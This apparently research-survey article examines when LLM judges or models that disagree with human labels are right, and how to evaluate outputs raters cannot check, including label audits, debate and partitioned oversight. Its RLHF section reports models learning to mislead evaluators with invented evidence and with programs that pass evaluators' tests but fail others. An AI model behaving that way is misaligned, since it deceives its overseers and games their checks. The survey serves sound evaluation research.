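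Another vote by similar raters won't show whether the judge or the label is wrong, but a calculation can. For a dosing question, the evaluator can multiply the patient's weight by the recommended dose per kilogram. If the weight is missing, the item is probably indeterminate. In mathematics, a proof can settle the disagreement. A later outcome can also settle it if the outcome depends closely enough on whether the verdict was correct. A forecast that comes true is good evidence, but one patient surviving an overdose doesn't show that the dose was safe.

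When no calculation or outcome can settle the disagreement, better-informed people, such as a pharmacist with a reference book, can re-examine the item. They should not know which verdict came from the judge, so that they can't defer to one side. To check whether the fourth explanation applies, the evaluator can ask the judge and the raters a narrower question, such as "Is this dose safe?", and see whether they still disagree.

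### Checking the items on which judges differ

These checks are expensive, so it matters which items get them. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items and agree on 900. They are either both right or both wrong on each of those 900, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the other 100. If an expert checks the 100 and sides with the first judge on 63, that judge is right on 26 more items than the second, a lead of 2.6 percentage points. A random sample of 100 items would contain only about ten disputed ones, and chance could easily hide a lead that small.

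In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), two GPT-5.5 judges scored AI agents' attempts to reproduce figures from machine-learning papers. One judge used a marking guide written for each task, and the other used the same general instructions every time. From 131 suitable tasks, the researchers chose ten on which the judges disagreed most, with no more than one task per paper. Nineteen people who had or were working towards a PhD then ranked six attempts at a task without knowing which agent had produced them.

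These experts sided with the judge that used the marking guide on 63% of the disputed pairs, which isn't significantly better than chance (p = 0.109), even with 76 rankings. The experts were also an unreliable tiebreaker, since two of them agreed on the order of only about 65% of pairs. When the judge with the marking guide was run twice, it ordered about 83% of pairs the same way, but that consistency doesn't show that its rankings were correct.

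The study measured which judge was closer to expert taste. That is partly separate from whether an attempt really tested the paper's claim, which someone could partly check by rerunning the code. Checking only disputed items also misses the mistakes that both judges make. Both judges were the same model with different instructions, so they may well have shared many mistakes.

### Audits of test labels

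Researchers were using disagreement to find wrong labels before LLM judges were common. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known image, text and audio datasets for items where a trained model strongly favoured a label other than the official one. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets, and judged whether the official label, the model's label, both or neither fitted.

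On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of all the labels in the ten collections were wrong, a minimum because nobody checked the labels that the method hadn't flagged. For ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the 5,440 flagged labels divided like this:

| What most of the five workers chose | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
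| The official label | 2,524 | 46% |
| The model's label | 1,428 | 26% |
| Both labels | 597 | 11% |
| Neither label | 293 | 5% |
| No majority | 598 | 11% |

The paper counts every row except the first as a label error. But the workers preferred the model's label in only about a quarter of cases, and the images that fitted both labels seem more ambiguous than mislabeled. A flag was therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but not to replace it with the model's.

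The workers also decided by majority vote. They could compare example images of both labels, which probably made them better informed than the original labellers, but Northcutt and colleagues still found wrong corrections that all five workers had accepted.

The audit also found real models behaving somewhat like the vote-copying judge. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong official labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. ImageNet had too few mislabelled images to change how the models ranked, but a moderate increase would have been enough.

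Emotion labels are harder to audit than photograph labels because an unusual emotion label can still be reasonable. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs a text to classify and included the same text, with its official label, among the examples in the prompt. The LLM only had to repeat that label, so they treated a different answer as a sign that the label was unreasonable.

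One study showed GPT-4 tweets with their official labels, each listing up to 11 emotions, and checked whether it repeated those labels when classifying the tweets. People found 25 of 30 repeated labels reasonable, but only 4 of 30 unrepeated ones. They also preferred GPT-4's replacement to the official label in 41 of 56 cases. When GPT-4 classified tweets without seeing the official label, people preferred its answer in only 28 of 60 cases. So GPT-4's ordinary disagreement was little help in judging whether a label was wrong, while its failure to repeat a label it had just seen was quite informative. The method's usefulness also depended on the model. With Llama-3 70B, people found 19 of 30 repeated labels and 15 of 30 unrepeated ones reasonable, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

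This evidence is thin, because the people were six student researchers, all men in their twenties and colleagues of the researchers, and they used their own sense of what was "reasonable". A further test added little support. Chochlakis and colleagues trained a small classifier on the corrected tweets and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it identified the emotions. It scored 0.689 with the original labels throughout, 0.692 with corrected training and test labels, and 0.680 with only the training labels corrected.

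They found that LLMs rejected combined labels more often than the labels of individual raters. Taking a majority vote on each emotion separately can produce a combination that nobody chose. If one rater ticks joy and love, another joy and surprise, and a third love and surprise, the majority label contains all three emotions.

### Physics problems with calculable answers

Answers can be checked much more firmly in physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research problems whose answers could be verified but not guessed. They gave 50 of these to five AI agents. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 when it could search the web.

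The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Once the physicists corrected these, Astra's answers all turned out to be right. The experts could establish that the labels were wrong by finding the faulty steps instead of weighing one opinion against another.

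Two other problems did not fully specify their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues accepted more than one answer to each. These were indeterminate items, even in a field where people expect a single right answer. The review could also have missed mistakes that Astra and the physicists shared, because disagreement was what prompted the physicists to recheck their work.

A larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covered six older physics benchmarks. Physicists examined 308 apparent model errors and traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model.

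One grading program gave a model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, so the model was right by the benchmark's own standard. Another question, about the energy of a magnetic system, was faulty. It had no single answer because it didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

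The 19 do not establish that models are right about 94% of the time when they contradict a reference answer. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Careless slips tend to vary from one attempt to the next, so this selection removed many of the model's ordinary mistakes. The reviewers also saw the model's responses, which could have influenced them, though this matters little for algebra that anyone can check.

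### Journal decisions and peer reviews

Some studies compare a model with experts where the "correct" answer is another human judgement. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned 120 management papers into short pitches that gave the research question and theory but not the methods or results. People and models sorted the pitches into four tiers. The answer counted as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the paper, so guessing would be right 25% of the time:

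| Who sorted the pitches | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Small model trained on past journal decisions | 59.2% |
| Majority of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average editor or board member | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 frontier models without this training | 31.1% |

The editors' vote was tied on 31 pitches, which their majority figure leaves out. On the other 89, the majority matched the journal tier 37 times. A pair of trained models, used together, matched it on 32 of the 52 pitches that the majority got wrong, a count derived from another figure in the paper. By this measure, the dissenting models were often right against an expert vote.

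But the measure itself reflects the judgment of editors and reviewers, who decide what a journal publishes. A dull idea in a leading journal therefore counts as exceptional, and a good idea that several editors rejected may count as limited. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a journal's tier is a proxy for how a field judges work, not a measure of merit, and that their models may inherit the field's bias towards incremental research.

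The fourth explanation also fits. The journals had seen complete papers, including the results, while the panel saw only the pitches. The model was trained on 4,479 pitches, each labeled with the tier it ended up in. It predicted where a paper would appear better than the editors did, but that doesn't show they were wrong about which ideas were good. Checking whether the papers' findings hold up in later studies would be a better test, though many good ideas lead to disappointing results.

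A 2026 Harvard working paper on peer review has a similar limitation. It found that editors preferred AI-written reviews, but an editor may like a review because it is thorough and well organised, even if its main objection is wrong. Researchers could compare the reviews' accuracy by inserting known errors into manuscripts and counting how many each kind of review caught.

### How often dissent is plain error

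A sceptic can accept all these cases and still say that when a model contradicts people, it is usually just wrong. That is often true, and the formula for agreement shows when. With two options and independent mistakes, if the judge's accuracy is a and the label's accuracy is m, then

P(judge is right, given that they disagree) = a(1 − m) / (a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m)

The judge is more likely to be right than the label only if a is greater than m. The table compares two kinds of label. The first is the majority of three raters who are each right 70% of the time, and the second is a careful label that is right 97% of the time:

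| Judge's accuracy | Chance the judge is right when it disagrees with the three-rater label | Chance when it disagrees with the careful label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 39% | 7% |
| 80% | 52% | 11% |
| 90% | 71% | 22% |
| 98% | 93% | 60% |

The same judge can therefore deserve the benefit of the doubt when it disagrees with a small lay panel but not when it disagrees with careful experts. The panel also affects which side looks like the dissenter. In the empathy study, for example, the LLM agreed with the experts more than the crowdworkers did.

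The weaker agents' results in TheoPhysEval support the sceptic. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 only 21. Together they failed 68 times, and few if any of those failures were due to errors in the answer key. Agreement between dissenters isn't a reliable sign that they are right either. Gemini and GLM both applied an earlier paper's formulas for five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional problem.

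Stronger models can also repeat a mistake. After Ansari and colleagues removed the flawed questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 21% of its attempts wrong. On one question, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The task was to add them, but each time the model added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead.

Six of the 11 frontier models in the journal study never put a pitch in the lowest tier, although a quarter of the pitches belonged there. Their disagreement with the answer key seems to reflect leniency more than insight.

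A judge's dissent can be useful even when it is usually wrong. If a judge contradicts careful labels on 100 items and is right on 22 of them, checking those 100 finds 22 wrong labels, whereas checking 100 labels at random would find about three. That the judge is wrong in most of these disagreements is a good reason not to replace the labels automatically, but the disputed labels are still worth checking.

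### The surprisingly popular answer

When no calculation or better-informed reviewer can settle a question, raters' predictions of each other's answers can sometimes reveal that a minority is right. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking each person what the right answer is and what share of the others will give each answer. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose a different one.

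Suppose a chatbot says that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 of 100 raters approve. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. The raters who approve expect 80% of the panel to approve. Those who object expect 71% to approve, because they know how easy the mistake is to make. The average prediction is

0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 71% ≈ 77%

Only 65% approved the answer. The other 35% rejected it, more than the predicted 23%, so the method correctly rejects the answer.

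To see why this can work, suppose raters know that about 90% of people would approve a claim like this if it were true, and about 65% if it were false. A rater who isn't sure whether the claim is true will predict something between 65% and 90%. The actual vote will then be higher than the average prediction if the claim is true and lower if it is false. Comparing the two therefore identifies the right answer, even though most people approve in both cases.

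Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

The method depends on the people who are right expecting to be outnumbered. If both groups instead think most people agree with them, those who approve might predict 75% approval and those who object 40%. The average prediction would then be about 63%, slightly below the real 65%, so the method would endorse the wrong answer. The method also has no special authority on matters of taste, where a surprisingly popular opinion may be no better than the usual one.

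The method also works poorly with panels of three. In the Philadelphia example, it would overturn every two-to-one vote to approve. If each rater has a 90% chance of approving a true claim, three raters will split this way on about 24% of true claims. The method would wrongly reject 27% of true claims, compared with 3% for a simple majority. It would still reject more false claims, so whether it helped overall would depend on how many of the chatbot's claims were false.

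The method also can't overturn a unanimous vote. If all the raters approve, approval can't be less popular than they predicted, so the method won't help when no one on the panel can recognize an output's faults.

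## Judging outputs that raters cannot check

Sometimes an output is too advanced for anyone on a panel to recognise its faults. An output is superhuman relative to its raters if they can neither produce it nor reliably tell it from a flawed one. The two prime factors of a 200-digit number don't meet this definition, because although few people could find them, anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

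Whether an output is superhuman, in the sense that raters cannot check it, depends on the raters and their working conditions. A dose calculation may be superhuman for a lay panel even if a pharmacist could check it in a minute, and a long program may be superhuman for an engineer who has ten minutes to read it.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and three quarters of each group read well. The raters can't check the answers, so they approve the ones that read well. Three judges would then compare like this:

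| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Answers judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves only right answers | 55% | 100% |
| Approves every answer | 75% | 60% |
| Approves whatever reads well | 100% | 55% |

Ranking the judges by agreement reverses their correct order. The perfect judge also has a kappa of 0, so an evaluator would think it was guessing. If the wrong answers read better than the right ones, the perfect judge's kappa would be negative. A model trained on these labels could raise its score by making its wrong answers more persuasive, much as training can amplify sycophancy.

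### RLHF and hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They used tasks with known answers and made them hard to check by limiting the evaluators' time. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases.

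The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance site Upwork and ten engineering and computer science students. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output was produced before or after RLHF. The models had seven billion parameters, which was small even then.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar answers and another on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too little human data to do this for programming. Since their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. The results were:

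| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF | Change in approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the reading task, the evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If every question were equally hard and the evaluators erred independently, a majority of three would be wrong about 63% of the time.

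Part of the rise in errors came from evaluators rejecting correct answers. Assuming the share of correct answers did not change, the first row implies that evaluators wrongly approved about 11 more answers in every hundred and wrongly rejected about five more. In programming, nearly all the additional errors came from evaluators approving faulty programs.

After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. The reward in the programming task encouraged this, but it resembled how the evaluators actually behaved. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two easy tests and only 0.49 with whether the program worked, so scoring judges by agreement with the evaluators would have favoured one that ran two easy tests over one that was always right.

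Wen and colleagues also tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on these models, which nobody had trained to mislead.

Three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, and readers without a time limit had established the right answers. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when raters can't check an output, but not how often raters of current systems are in that position.

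### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation from the model might help raters judge an answer they can't check alone. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined in *Justified or Just Convincing?* whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call error verifiability. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a rater who accepts every answer from a usually correct model is right most of the time without catching any errors.

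One measure sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater would judge it correctly without seeing the explanation. The score is raters' average accuracy across the four groups when they do see the explanation. Each group has equal weight, so a rater who accepts every answer scores 50%.

In a small study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that drop could easily be chance, but there was no sign that explanations helped. Explanations did help LLM raters that had to judge without reasoning first, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. Letting the same LLMs reason briefly without the explanation raised it just as much, to 85.0%.

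In Zhu and colleagues' larger tests, which used LLM raters, better models did not give more useful explanations. Before training on preferences, one model's explanations exposed 71.7% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that the raters would have accepted without an explanation. After training, they exposed 60.2%. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the least useful explanations. Strong models make fewer easy mistakes, so their remaining errors may be harder to spot whatever the explanation. Sorting answers into four groups only partly corrects for this.

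Rewording the explanations or adding statements of confidence didn't help consistently. New information did help, such as the results of an outside fact-check or inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at a maths problem. A model's explanation of its own wrong answer often contains nothing that would reveal the mistake.

### Researchers' opinions as labels

Wen and Zhu used tasks with known answers. For other tasks, nobody has a right answer even after a long and expensive review. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), unrelated to the graphic design benchmark of the same name, tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The value of such a proposal may depend on how future AI systems behave. In their summary, Baig and colleagues write that on the hardest tasks to verify, "we have to use human judgment as ground truth".

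Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored them from 1 (typical of an LLM) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher), with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for the first scores and four for discussion.

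At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from a different discussion, so this figure doesn't simply reflect two people persuading each other. But discussion did not raise agreement across the board:

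| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Most of the improvement from 53% to 68% therefore comes from discarding the less confident judgements. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion involved strong confidence, so the rise from 59% to 68% is uncertain.

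To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the original 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, each labelled with one researcher's preference. One person supplied 38 of the labels, and three people supplied 79.

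Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other suitable researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by drawing a score for each proposal from people outside the labeller's discussion and comparing the two. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60% too. Fable 5 was probably doing better than guessing, though, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. It rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time.

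Fable 5 also matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model matched only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often judged by that anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

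### What a low score means

A score near 50% shows that a model can't predict these researchers' preferences. That matters to a laboratory that wants a model to replace researchers' feedback, which is one of the uses Baig and colleagues have in mind. The score doesn't show that the model would choose worse research, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worthwhile. The perfect judge in the example of the 100 answers also appeared to be guessing.

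That explanation of the models' scores is probably too generous. Reversing the order of two proposals, which has nothing to do with the quality of the research, could shift a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. The researchers' agreement with each other also suggests that they share some standard, though it doesn't show whether that standard identifies good research.

A higher score wouldn't prove that a model can judge research either. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often reasoned about which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model could therefore score well by learning about the raters instead of the research.

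The comparison with people is also uneven, because the 77% comes from researchers who had all discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone. A more exact claim is that the models predicted the labels less accurately than the researchers did after a discussion.

Filtering for agreement removes several kinds of disagreement. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and found that about 37% of disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text, unclear instructions and ignorance of earlier work. It makes sense to remove those. Another 21% arose because raters weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in those cases there may be no single right rating.

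A further 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Someone may well be right on these questions, but nobody yet knows who, so better judgement would be most valuable here. A test restricted to pairs that researchers already agree on will contain few such questions.

The filter also left few excellent proposals. Of the 50 in the benchmark, 25 had scores of 1 or 2 and only two had a 5. TASTE therefore mostly tests whether a model can tell a weak proposal from a passable one. If one of the 135 proposals was better than the researchers could appreciate, they may well have given it a middling score with little confidence, in which case the filter would have removed it.

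### Checks, outcomes and consistency

The best replacement for a vote is a check that does not depend on how impressive the output looks. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof that no one on a panel could follow, and a computer can run a program on thousands of inputs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Program tests have a similar weakness, since they cover only the cases someone thought to include. The faulty programs in the study by Wen and colleagues passed some tests and failed others.

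Evaluators can also wait for an outcome and judge by that. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) did this for a different part of research judgement from the one TASTE covers. A model received one of eight AI research problems, designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. The model's score depended on how well the resulting solution worked, and nobody voted on whether its experiments were sensible.

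Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for its experiments to reach the same score, an advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the TASTE results, which alone might have suggested that models would do badly, because TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance, while TASTE tests judgments about which problem and approach look best. TasteVal also relies on problems that produce a score within days. The effects of a safety proposal may take years to appear and may depend on events unrelated to its quality.

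When the real outcome takes too long to observe, researchers sometimes use a quicker substitute. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict how fast papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of research taste. Papers can gather citations because their topic is fashionable or because other researchers want to refute them.

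Consistency tests compare a model's answers with each other, so they need neither an outcome nor a known answer. An evaluator can ask a model the same question several times, or ask for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 100%. If the answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers may all repeat the same mistake. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed such a test on the physics question where it added the wrong three numbers in all four attempts.

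Developers can reward a model for being confident or for giving answers that agree with each other, without collecting any labels. In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it becomes to correlated errors and to models that exploit it. For example, a model rewarded for consistency can learn to repeat the same wrong answer.

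### Debate and other help for raters

Another approach gives human raters help. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which made the better case. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose when the opponents are equally capable. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with reading questions from the collection Wen and colleagues used. People who could not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

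In that experiment the debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. So the judges had some solid evidence even though they hadn't read the text. In a debate about whether a research programme will succeed, there may be no such evidence, and both sides could sound convincing.

Evaluators can also divide a long task into parts that people can check. A person who can't check a 300-page report might check a summary of each chapter, then a summary of those summaries. This assumes that the task divides cleanly and that there are no errors in how the parts fit together. Alternatively, developers can train an AI evaluator on easy problems with known answers and use it on harder ones, but then they must assume that what it learned still applies.

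Raters who use the same assistant can share its errors, as can raters who copy from the same chatbot. Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the assistant should provide information from outside the answer, such as a calculation or a source, because another fluent explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some problems span more fields than any one expert knows. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

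Suppose each question has four possible answers and a specialist for each. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is right. About a quarter of the time the specialist says yes, which gives an ordinary label. Otherwise the evaluator learns only that one answer is wrong.

When a specialist has ruled out an answer, a system that gives the right answer always avoids it. A system that gives a wrong answer has a one in three chance of having picked the answer that was ruled out, because the evaluator chose the specialist at random. If the system's accuracy is A, the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer is therefore

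q = 1 − (1 − A)/3

Rearranging gives A = 3q − 2, or, for K possible answers,

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose 400 questions produce 100 ordinary labels and 300 ruled-out answers, and the system avoids the ruled-out answer on 276 of the 300. Then q is 276/300 = 0.92, and the system's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76, or 76%.

These labels carry less information than ordinary ones. The standard error from the 300 ruled-out answers is about 4.7 points, compared with 2.5 for 300 ordinary labels. To match n ordinary labels, an evaluator needs

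n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

ruled-out answers, which is about 3.6 times as many here and 11.5 times as many with ten possible answers. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the two kinds of label. If the 100 ordinary labels point to a similar accuracy, using all 400 brings the standard error down to about 3.2 points.

Choosing the specialist at random is essential. If specialists instead volunteered whichever answers they found easiest to rule out, they would tend to pick absurd ones that the system would never give, so its estimated accuracy would approach 100% however often it was wrong.

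The specialists also have to be right when they rule out an answer. If each specialist in the example wrongly rejected the correct answer 5% of the time, the estimate for a system that is right 76% of the time would fall to about 73%, because the system would lose credit for correct answers that a specialist rejected. The method also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one, which is available for many diagnoses but not for a research proposal or an essay.

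### How many labels a judge can save

Trustworthy labels for difficult outputs are expensive, so evaluators would like to collect a few and have an LLM judge label the rest. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check a random 200 of them and approve 70%, while the judge approves 82% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate seems to be 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 68%.

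Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that unbiased corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of expert labels needed if the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the model under test answers correctly. An evaluator who would have needed 400 expert labels still needs at least 200, however many verdicts the judge adds.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. At best, the judge makes each expert label worth

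1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge is right about 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Then ρ² is about 0.39, and 200 expert labels do the work of about 328. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no better than the model.

A judge can agree with the truth on most answers and still save no expert labels. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the truth on 95% of them, but its verdicts don't help to find the errors.

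Using a weaker judge without correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and five more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. If the evaluator uses the judge's answers as the answer key, A loses five points for being right where the judge is wrong, and B loses 15. A therefore scores 95% and B scores 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%, and a perfect model would score only 80%.

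Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. When they graded ten leading models on the MMLU exam using answers from Llama-3 70B, which got 79% of the questions right, the models' ranking changed substantially.

The limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A judge that can check a proof much more easily than the model can write one could reduce the number of expert labels further. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw reductions of more than half, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Halving the number of labels is still worthwhile when experts need hours for each question, but the method requires a random sample of outputs that someone can label correctly. If the outputs are beyond every available expert, an evaluator would first have to get those labels from a proof,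 a test or an outcome.
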